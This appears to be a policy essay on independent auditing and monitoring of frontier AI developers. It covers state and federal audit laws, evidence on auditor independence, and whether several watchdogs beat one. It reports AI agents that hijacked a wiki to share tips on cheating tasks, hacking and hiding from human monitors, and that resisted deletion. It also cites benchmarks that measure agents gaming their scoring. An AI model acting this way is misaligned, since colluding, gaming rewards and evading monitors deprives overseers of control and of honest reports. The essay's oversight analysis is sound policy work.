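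From 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an auditor each year. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor must have access to expertise in frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, but it may forbid copying and require that sensitive files be read on its premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and explains any material deviations. The state receives only a redacted copy of the report. The attorney general can seek a fine if a developer skips the audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

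The audit tests whether a company keeps its promises, not whether the promises are good enough. An auditor could discover that Alder's monitor was off for six weeks, but she would have little to object to if Alder's promise were vague.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* reports that three technology trade groups opposed it because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. New York had dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiations in which industry was heavily involved. The trade groups were right that standards were missing, and the first auditors will have to choose many of their own benchmarks. But few firms will train auditors for audits that nobody is required to buy, so waiting for the profession to mature could mean waiting indefinitely. The 2028 start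 date gives auditors some time to prepare.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. It would require an annual compliance audit, much like Illinois's, of developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO is a private body, licensed by the government, that judges whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

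The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a new under secretary in the Commerce Department license private auditors. An applicant would have to submit a plan that covers its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will recommend and check repairs, which subcontractors it will use, and its staff's qualifications. The under secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

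Under the bill, a developer hires its own verifier, but the bill doesn't set the fee or specify who pays it, though presumably the developer would. The section on compliance audits forbids payment that depends on the result, but the section on verifiers does not. Commerce would have to address this in its conflict-of-interest rules, which must also require verifiers to disclose their funding sources.

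Supervision is the strongest part of the bill. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate changes before the government sees it. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether it thinks those steps are enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted version. If an official thinks the redactions go too far, the under secretary can read the original and rule on them. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings.

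The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, it departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, it loses its independence, or its methods become obsolete. A verifier also loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing.

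Under the bill, licensed verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, since a single disaster could cost far more than any small company or its insurer could pay. But the bill protects even grossly careless verifiers. Capping damages at a multiple of the verifier's fees would keep the risk insurable and still make careless verifiers pay.

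The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. In return, some federal rules would be stricter. A developer would have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

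The bill is unlikely to pass soon. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows only its introduction and its referral to two House committees. The National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026) reports that Congress began the last three weeks of its term at the start of December. Sponsors must reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by the end of the term. Even if the bill passed, verification would take time to start. Commerce would have 180 days to write its rules. Once it licensed the first verifier with capacity for a client, developers would have up to a year to retain one.

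### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts could require independent assessments of risk sooner. In July its Senate passed an economic development bill that would require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit and, at least every 120 days, an independent evaluation of their models' catastrophic risks. No US state has required such evaluations, as Ryan notes in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026).

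The Massachusetts Senate's *Text of amendment (471)* (2026) would require developers to publish a risk report and update it at least every 180 days. The report would have to cover internal models materially more capable than any the developer has released. Evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models, examine how far those models can automate AI research, and state whether they disagree with the developer's risk report or its redactions. They would publish their own findings, so the developer would not control the public version, though the law would allow some redactions.

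The amendment also does the most to make evaluators financially independent of the developer. Before accepting a job, an evaluator would have to certify its independence to the state's attorney general and list its other recent work for the developer. The developer could pay only if no other funding was available. The attorney general would arrange public or pooled funding if the legislature provided money. The attorney general would also explore a licensing system and could publish ratings of evaluators.

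Anthropic supports the proposal. OpenAI prefers the Illinois model and argues that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. That is a fair description of the effort involved. The worry about delay is weaker, because the amendment sets dates for evaluations but doesn't make any release wait for one. The state also couldn't use the findings to stop a company from developing AI.

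The House version of the bill contains no rules on frontier AI. Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July, and the bill expires if they don't finish by 5 January 2027. It was still stuck on 3 December, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). In November the House majority leader said he didn't expect the legislature to finish all 13 bills then in negotiation, as Lisinski reported in *Lower your expectations* (2026).

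| | White House accord | Illinois | FRONTIER Act verifiers | Massachusetts Senate evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Voluntary; signed September 2026 | Law; audits from January 2028 | In House committees | In negotiation; expires 5 January 2027 |
| **Question** | Do the company's controls work? | Does the company follow the law and its own framework? | Are the safeguards adequate? | How large are the risks, and is the company's account of them sound? |
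| **Frequency** | Unclear | Yearly | At least every six months | At least every 120 days |
| **Who chooses** | Company | Company | Company, from licensed bodies | Company |
| **Who pays** | Unclear | Company | Not specified | Other sources if available; otherwise the company |
| **Government's power over a bad auditor** | None | No licence to revoke | Must revoke the licence | May publish ratings; licensing under study |

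### How much confidence an audit can give

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust.

At level 1, the auditor mostly examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described this as the peak of current practice. Level 2 requires the auditor to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the whole company. Auditors take still less for granted at levels 3 and 4, and at level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company.

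For example, a level 1 auditor might test Alder's monitor on sample transcripts and accept Alder's word that it covers every team. A level 2 auditor might compare the monitor's logs with a list of internal projects and interview the engineers, which would probably reveal the gap in coverage. But Alder could still deceive her by leaving a whole project off the list. To rule that out, she would need evidence that Alder couldn't fake, such as tamper-proof records of everything its chips had run.

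Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI because auditors can already do it. They recommend level 2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. Nobody can yet carry out audits at levels 3 and 4, for technical and organisational reasons, so a law requiring them would lead to either no audits or false assurances. Level 2 is ambitious but realistic, because it mainly requires access and staff time, and the assessors now embedded at OpenAI already have some of that access.

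None of the American proposals specifies how confident an auditor must be. An Illinois auditor may see enough to reach assurance level 2, but she could also sign a report based largely on interviews with managers. A legislature could fix this by requiring auditors to state the assurance level in each report.

An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one of them fails. The FRONTIER Act similarly gives verifiers seven days to report after they determine that an earlier finding no longer holds. In Illinois, an out-of-date report could remain in place for nearly a year.

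### What happens when a company pays its own auditor

Even if result-based fees are banned, the developer keeps its main source of influence over an auditor, because it chooses whom to hire next year. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required certain industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

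Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the state's regulator and 473 plants over two years. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, with a fixed fee high enough to cover proper measurements. A separate team repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

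Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from hiring better people.

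The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the 50th percentile for pollution to about the 42nd. The heaviest polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for them. Accurate reports would have reduced pollution much less without a regulator able to act on them.

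The experiment tested random assignment, the central pool, the repeat measurements and the bonuses together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A legislature that copied only the cheapest part might get a much smaller benefit.

Credit ratings show that this influence can operate without outright fraud. Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that Moody's gave the same bonds higher ratings than Standard & Poor's did during this period. After Standard & Poor's also began charging companies in 1974, its ratings rose to match. Decades later, the agencies gave their top rating to thousands of securities built from risky mortgages. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006, according to the official American inquiry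 into the financial crisis.

Competition did not solve this problem. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults. This finding is a problem for supporters of the FRONTIER Act who expect competition to raise standards. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that no developer will want a verifier with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. That may be true, but a developer may not want a strict one either, and because developers are the customers under the bill, verifiers would compete to give them what they value.

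Companies that choose to be audited have some reason to pick a strict auditor, since they want to convince insurers and business customers. A legal duty to be audited weakens this incentive, because every developer then needs a report whether or not anyone believes it. Something similar happened with bonds when financial rules required many investors to hold highly rated securities, which created demand for high ratings as well as accurate ones.

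### What changed after Enron

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Andersen risked losing both fees if it upset Enron's managers. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also moved the power to hire and dismiss auditors from managers to independent board members and required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years.

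The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can fine or ban them. A levy on public companies and brokers pays for most of its work, so its budget doesn't depend on pleasing the accounting firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards.

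There is some evidence that inspecting auditors improves their work. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Those in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections were more likely than those in countries that didn't to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. But the companies still choose and pay their auditors, and bad audits remain common. In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed. It picks many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

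Inspectors can be compromised too. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, through people it had hired from the board and a contact still working there. AI is a much smaller field, and an official who licenses verifiers one year might want to work for one the next, so a cooling-off period should apply to officials as well as assessors.

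### A market with half a dozen clients

Perhaps half a dozen AI developers would count as very large under the FRONTIER Act, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, and the PCAOB oversees audits of thousands of companies. If three licensed verifiers split six developers equally, losing one client would cost a verifier half its income from this work, so the pressure to please clients would be greater than in Gujarat. Massachusetts would require evaluators to have "no financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer, and a verifier in this position probably could not meet that requirement.

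Random assignment would still work in such a small market, but less well. A developer would draw its previous verifier a third of the time, and their staff would get to know one another. But more importantly, the developer couldn't get rid of a verifier for being strict. It could still object to one for a stated reason, such as ties to a competitor, and an official could decide whether the reason was good enough.

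A common fund would be easy to set up, since New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers for the cost of running their AI laws. If each assessment costs $5 million and each developer needs two a year, six developers would pay $60 million a year. Each developer's $10 million share would be about 0.3% of yearly AI spending for a company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold.

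Repeat checks are harder to transfer to AI. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument, but two honest experts may disagree about whether Alder's safeguards are adequate, so a different answer doesn't prove that the first verifier was lenient. However, an assessment also contains many factual statements that a government can recheck, such as the share of agents' actions that a monitor read or the number of escapes that a company recorded. If a report contains 100 such statements, ten of them false, and the government rechecks 20 at random, it has about a 90% chance of catching at least one false statement. It could do this even with only one verifier to supervise.

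Without such checks, regulators might have to judge verifiers by whether disasters happen, which would reveal very little. Suppose a careful verifier keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 1% per developer each year and a careless one allows 2%. With two clients each, the careful verifier has a 90% chance of a clean record after five years, and the careless one 82%. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification, praises the bill for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice, but for catastrophic risks that could be too late. The under secretary's power to order extra assessments is therefore more valuable than the power to punish failure, if she uses it at random and not only after an incident.

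Having few verifiers also makes it hard to revoke a licence. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left only four large accounting firms. Three years later, prosecutors let KPMG settle a criminal case over illegal tax shelters for $456 million, and many observers thought they feared reducing the number to three. A regulator with three verifiers would face the same problem, so it needs milder penalties that it can credibly use. The FRONTIER Act forbids verifiers from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but it sets fines only for developers. Commerce should also be able to fine a verifier, bar the individuals responsible, or reassign one of its clients.

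### Who should make the final decision?

Some critics would let private auditors investigate AI systems but not decide whether their safeguards are acceptable. This objection applies strongly to the FRONTIER Act, which treats safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor may be good at estimating the chance that a model helps someone make a weapon, but technical skill can't settle how much medical research would have to speed up to justify that chance. This is a political question, and the people who bear the risk can't vote out a private auditor.

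Formally, the bill leaves that power with the government. A verifier can criticise a developer but can't block a model. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Only the secretary can then suspend the model, including its internal use, for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable 90-day periods. The developer can demand a hearing and later go to court. The bill would bar officials from using other laws to restrict a model on these grounds. That would have mattered in June 2026, when the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

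The bill is weaker on dangers that are serious but not imminent. If a verifier found Alder's safeguards inadequate, Alder would have to publish the finding and describe what it planned to do. The bill doesn't directly require Alder to fix the safeguards, though Commerce's rules might. A better law would let the under secretary order specific repairs after an adverse finding, with a deadline and a right of appeal.

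The government also needs enough experts of its own to challenge a verifier's findings, or its final decision will be a formality. An earlier draft of the bill authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. The FRONTIER Act has no such provision, but King, who supports the bill, still wants Congress to fund the centre generously. Private verification can reduce the number of specialists a government needs, but an agency with none couldn't tell a good verifier from a bad one.

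### Would licences protect incumbents?

Economists have long warned that established firms can use licensing to keep competitors out. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds would spare AI start-ups, but King worries that they would spare some large developers too. Because a company must pass both thresholds, a laboratory that spent heavily but had little revenue would escape verification. It would also have only the lighter duties under the state laws. King would apply the rule to any company that passed either threshold. The under secretary could also raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so developers that learned to train dangerous models with less computing could drop out of the system.

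The worry is more serious for the verifiers themselves. A small group with one excellent test for biological risks may be unable to write a plan for every kind of catastrophe or get through months of licensing. The first few organisations to get licences could then help define good practice and make it harder for others to qualify. In credit rating, for example, American regulators recognised only a few agencies for decades and never clearly explained how a new one could join them.

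The FRONTIER Act lets a licensed verifier subcontract parts of its work to specialists, but a small specialist group would then depend on a larger rival for business. Massachusetts would let a developer hire several evaluators for different risks, as long as together they covered everything, and would have the attorney general support new organisations. Commerce could combine the two approaches by issuing narrower licences, for example for biological risks or for monitoring internal agents. The FRONTIER Act also requires a yearly report to Congress on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers and any barriers to entry. If the first reports showed only two or three verifiers, Congress would have reason to simplify the licences before those firms became too important to lose.

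## Are several monitoring bodies better than one?

Several kinds of outsiders already monitor frontier developers, though nobody planned the combination. In 2026 government institutes tested OpenAI's models, four organisations agreed to work inside the company, California sued it, and volunteers searched the web for traces of its agents. The main argument for having several bodies is that those with different funders, methods, access and legal powers fail for different reasons, though a single strong body would be simpler.

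Events in 2026 gave some support to the argument for having several monitoring bodies. After the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations, METR and Britain's AISI kept publishing theirs. American policy cut AISI off from new models for about six weeks, but it didn't affect the EU's legal right to demand access. A company can't dismiss an attorney general the way it can decline to invite an assessor back. To silence all of these monitors, it would have to win over governments, charities and newsrooms, which want different things.

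### How much does each extra body add?

Suppose three bodies each catch 60% of the serious problems at a developer, and their failures are unrelated. The chance that all three miss a problem is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so together they catch 93.6%.

Now suppose that in 20% of cases the developer withholds the evidence from everyone, and that each body catches 75% of the rest. Each body alone still catches 60% (0.8 × 0.75), so its record looks the same as before. But the three together catch only about 79% (0.8 × (1 − 0.25³)), and adding more such bodies couldn't raise that above 80%.

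| Who is watching | Problems that at least one of them catches |
|---|---|
| **One body** | 60% |
| **Three bodies with unrelated failures** | 93.6% |
| **Three bodies, with the evidence withheld from all of them in 20% of cases** | 79% |
| **Four bodies in the same position** | 80% |
| **Two of those bodies and a hotline that catches 30% of all problems** | 82.5% |
| **Two of those bodies and a regulator that catches 60% of all problems** | 90% |

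The hotline and the regulator in the table get evidence that the developer's managers don't control, so they catch withheld problems as often as they catch other problems. The hotline is half as good as a third assessor, but it adds 7.5 percentage points, compared with 3.75 for the assessor.

Comparing their findings wouldn't show monitoring bodies how many problems a developer had hidden from all of them. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both, and two assessors could estimate the number of problems in the same way. If a developer has 100 problems and hides 20 from both assessors, each might find 60 of the rest, with 45 in common. The standard estimate would then be 60 × 60 / 45, or 80 problems, which omits the 20 that the developer hid.

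These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI assessors. Several bodies can also fail together for reasons other than withheld evidence. If they all use the same AI model to read transcripts, they all miss what it misses. If they run the same published test, training a model on that test can mislead them all. Bodies that depend on one donor may all avoid a subject the donor dislikes, or close in the same year. Before adding another assessor, a government should ask whether the new one would have different evidence, tools or funding.

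### The message board that volunteers found

One incident in 2026 came to light only because outsiders used a method that no official scheme used. In May, AI agents hijacked DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming, and used it as a private message board for roughly two months (Fortune, 2026). They made more than 15,000 edits, sharing tips for cheating on tasks, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backups.

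Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks but said nothing publicly. NDTV carried the Reuters report as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack were examining a different incident. SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report this one, since nobody was hurt.

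Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, found the messages in late August by searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents, which didn't require OpenAI's permission. About half the agents had given themselves names such as "OpenAIResearcher", the server logs pointed to a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards. The researchers couldn't tell from the wiki when OpenAI's leaders had found out, but journalists learned this from people who talked to them.

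The volunteers soon found more sites, and Fortune (2026) reported that the agents on them also seemed to be OpenAI's. But according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), most of the new sites hadn't been traced to any company. The volunteers could read the agents' messages but not the developers' logs. Their method also finds only agents that post in public, so it would have missed these agents if they had used a private server.

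### Employees who want to warn someone

Employees can notice a weakness before it causes an incident. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026) reports this account in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, citing a letter to OpenAI from 20 House Democrats, who in turn cite the New York Times. The public heard of the warnings only in late September, more than two months after the attack.

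In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly protect people who report crimes or other violations, and the risks that worried the signatories weren't illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

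California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law to the authorities or to a manager who can act on it. These employees can sue the company, whereas only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules. But the protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). For example, an engineer who discovers while repairing a server that the company's automated monitor is off might not qualify.

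She might still have protection under an older California law, which covers any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government. SB 53 makes published frameworks binding, so she could report the switched-off monitor as a violation if Alder's framework says the monitor reads every agent's actions. A vague promise would give her a much weaker case, so specific promises protect employees as well as inform the public.

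Congress is considering broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if it is neither illegal nor catastrophic. It would also bar agreements that force workers to settle such disputes in private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest proposal so far, and Grassley's office says 22 groups wrote in support. In June 2026 Grassley and a Democratic colleague proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley tried to fast-track his own bill in September, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

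The bill offers no rewards, unlike the American scheme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10–30% of large penalties. Copying that percentage wouldn't achieve much under the state AI laws, because the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. The reward would then be at most $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. Well-paid AI researchers would probably care more about a quick way to get their jobs and equity back.

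These laws also barely cover talking to outside assessors. OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October after an investigation. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, the company was looking for the source of a press leak about the design of its Astra model and suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Security staff asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages with him.

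OpenAI says it fired them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. His account appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by people who help AI whistleblowers.

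Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. SB 53 might not help them, because an outside research group is neither a government authority nor a manager. A legislature could add approved assessors to the list of people employees may safely tell. Companies can also give permission in advance. Anthropic, for example, has told its staff to share information with METR, except in categories it considers likely to leak, such as model architectures.

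### Researchers without an invitation

Outside researchers who test a public AI product risk losing their accounts or being sued, because companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. In the March 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a "safe harbour" consisting of two promises. The legal promise is not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws, and the technical promise is to protect their accounts from suspension. Without the technical promise, a company could still end a study by closing the researcher's account. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

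Companies have since done more to pay for research than to protect it. Several offer bounties for getting past their safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for defeating GPT-5's biological safeguards, but participants had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such programmes help a company fix flaws it already worries about, but do little for a researcher who wants to study something the company would rather ignore, or to publish the result. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, published a standard promise of legal protection for AI researchers that its clients can adopt.

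The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to the original request. Signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models after release, and must not sue evaluators who follow certain rules over their tests or publications. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But companies choose which applicants get access. A safe harbour for everyone would protect more unusual research, although it would need clear limits, since a criminal could also claim to be testing a model.

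### Rivals, public trackers and the press

Rival developers have skilled testers, plenty of computing power and a commercial reason to find one another's faults. In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with dangerous requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and made more mistakes.

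Each company could see weaknesses that the other's standard tests didn't emphasise. But neither examined the other's unreleased models or internal records, and a company is unlikely to show those to a competitor. Rivals may also be lenient about practices they share. If every developer spends too little on monitoring, for example, none gains by pointing it out. Cooperation carries legal risks too. After several companies endorsed slowing AI development in September 2026, four customers sued under antitrust law (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Exchanging test results is easier to defend legally than agreeing on a pace of development, but a company's lawyers might still hesitate.

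Public trackers compare many companies' models on the same tests. The security start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in early December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. One measures how often an agent games its scoring instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases. Three other OpenAI models had the next-lowest rates, below the 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The rate was 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

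CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, shows why a second tracker is useful. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate on CheatBench, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. No OpenAI model was in the top two. The trackers may have tested different OpenAI models, and they define cheating differently, so neither result alone is enough to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. Both trackers found high rates for Grok and at least one Gemini model, and this finding is more convincing because their tests were different.

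Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia. An Nvidia model nevertheless did worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in text, failing 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan has a less visible tie to OpenAI through its co-founder, Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its Safety and Security Committee. There is no sign that this affected OpenAI's good scores, but it means the tracker and the committee are not fully separate. Trackers also mainly test systems the public can use, and developers can train future models to do well on well-known benchmarks.

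Journalists can protect a source and publish without a developer's approval. They have reported on dismissed warnings at OpenAI and on a draft law that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress. Technical assessors would not normally check a company's lobbying. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that such exposure works partly because companies fear losing staff who think their employer is behaving badly, and that it can work faster than legislation. But newspapers choose stories their readers will notice, so they might never report a gradual decline in the quality of a company's logs. Their sources also often have a grievance.

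### What more watchers cost

Each additional body with access to a developer's secrets increases the risk of a leak. If each has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, ten bodies have about an 18% chance of at least one. A leak can also hurt other watchers. In the Astra story, an article on a tech news site led to the leak investigation that ended with the dismissal of Korbak, METR's contact at OpenAI. Watchers who hold no secrets don't add to this risk, so a developer's fear of leaks is not a reason to oppose public trackers or people who search the web.

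More bodies also raise more false alarms. If each of three independent bodies wrongly objects to 10% of sound models, at least one of them will object to 27%. If a regulator waited until two of the three agreed, false alarms would fall to 2.8%, but in the example where their failures are unrelated, the three would then catch only 64.8% of real problems, barely more than one body alone. It makes more sense to let one body's objection start an inquiry and to require stronger evidence before punishing anyone.

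It wastes time for five assessors to ask the same engineer for the same logs. Repeating the analysis is more useful, because two people can read the same log differently. A developer could put common records in one secure archive that all approved bodies can use, but anything the developer leaves out would be missing for everyone, as in the 79% example. Each assessor should also be able to request a random sample of the original records.

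The shortage of experts makes these bodies less independent than they appear. Greenblatt, who investigated OpenAI while at Redwood Research, has since joined METR. In 2025, Von Arx of Nightingale co-wrote a METR report on models that cheat. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which also owns almost 80% of the world's AI computing power. METR uses computing credits from developers whose models it tests. If a government funded five new bodies, they might all have to recruit from the same small group of people.

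A choice of assessors also lets companies look for a lenient one, and American banking shows how much assessors can differ. Federal and state examiners take turns assessing many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, found that federal examiners lowered these banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed the downgrades by raising ratings more often. Alternating examiners revealed the state examiners' leniency but didn't eliminate it. An AI developer that can choose its assessor and advertise only the more favorable report can exploit leniency more easily than these banks, which can't choose who examines them in each round.

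Finally, people may try less hard when they expect someone else to catch a mistake. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, described this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) and also warned that extra safeguards can encourage managers to take bigger risks. Alder might release Birch sooner because five organisations had examined it, even if each had looked at a different small part and assumed someone else was checking the monitor.

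### A lead body, shared standards or reserved money?

A lead body would be the best remedy for that confusion. It could keep a public list of which body checks what, point out what nobody checks, and make sure somebody answers every serious warning. Whoever controls the lead body could control all the others, so it should have no power to stop them from publishing. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University does something similar for software flaws. It passes researchers' reports to the affected companies and normally makes a flaw public after 45 days, whether or not the company has fixed it.

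Shared standards do more to prevent companies from choosing lenient assessors. In September 2026 California enacted two laws that Lau and colleagues describe as state frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. A public register could list every assessment a developer commissions before the work begins, so that the developer couldn't quietly drop an unfavourable one. But if a standard also prescribes the tests, every assessor will overlook whatever its drafters overlooked. It would be safer to standardise independence, record-keeping and reporting, and to let each assessor spend a good part of the budget on tests it chooses.

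Reserved funding would make monitoring bodies less dependent on developers and a few donors. Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power, funded by governments and philanthropy. This would widen the pool of experts, but slowly, because training them takes years. Some of the money should go to people with no access agreement. If six developers each paid $10 million into a common fund, a tenth of it would support about 17 full-time researchers at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each, compared with the two, Von Arx and Byrd, who found the DseWiki messages.
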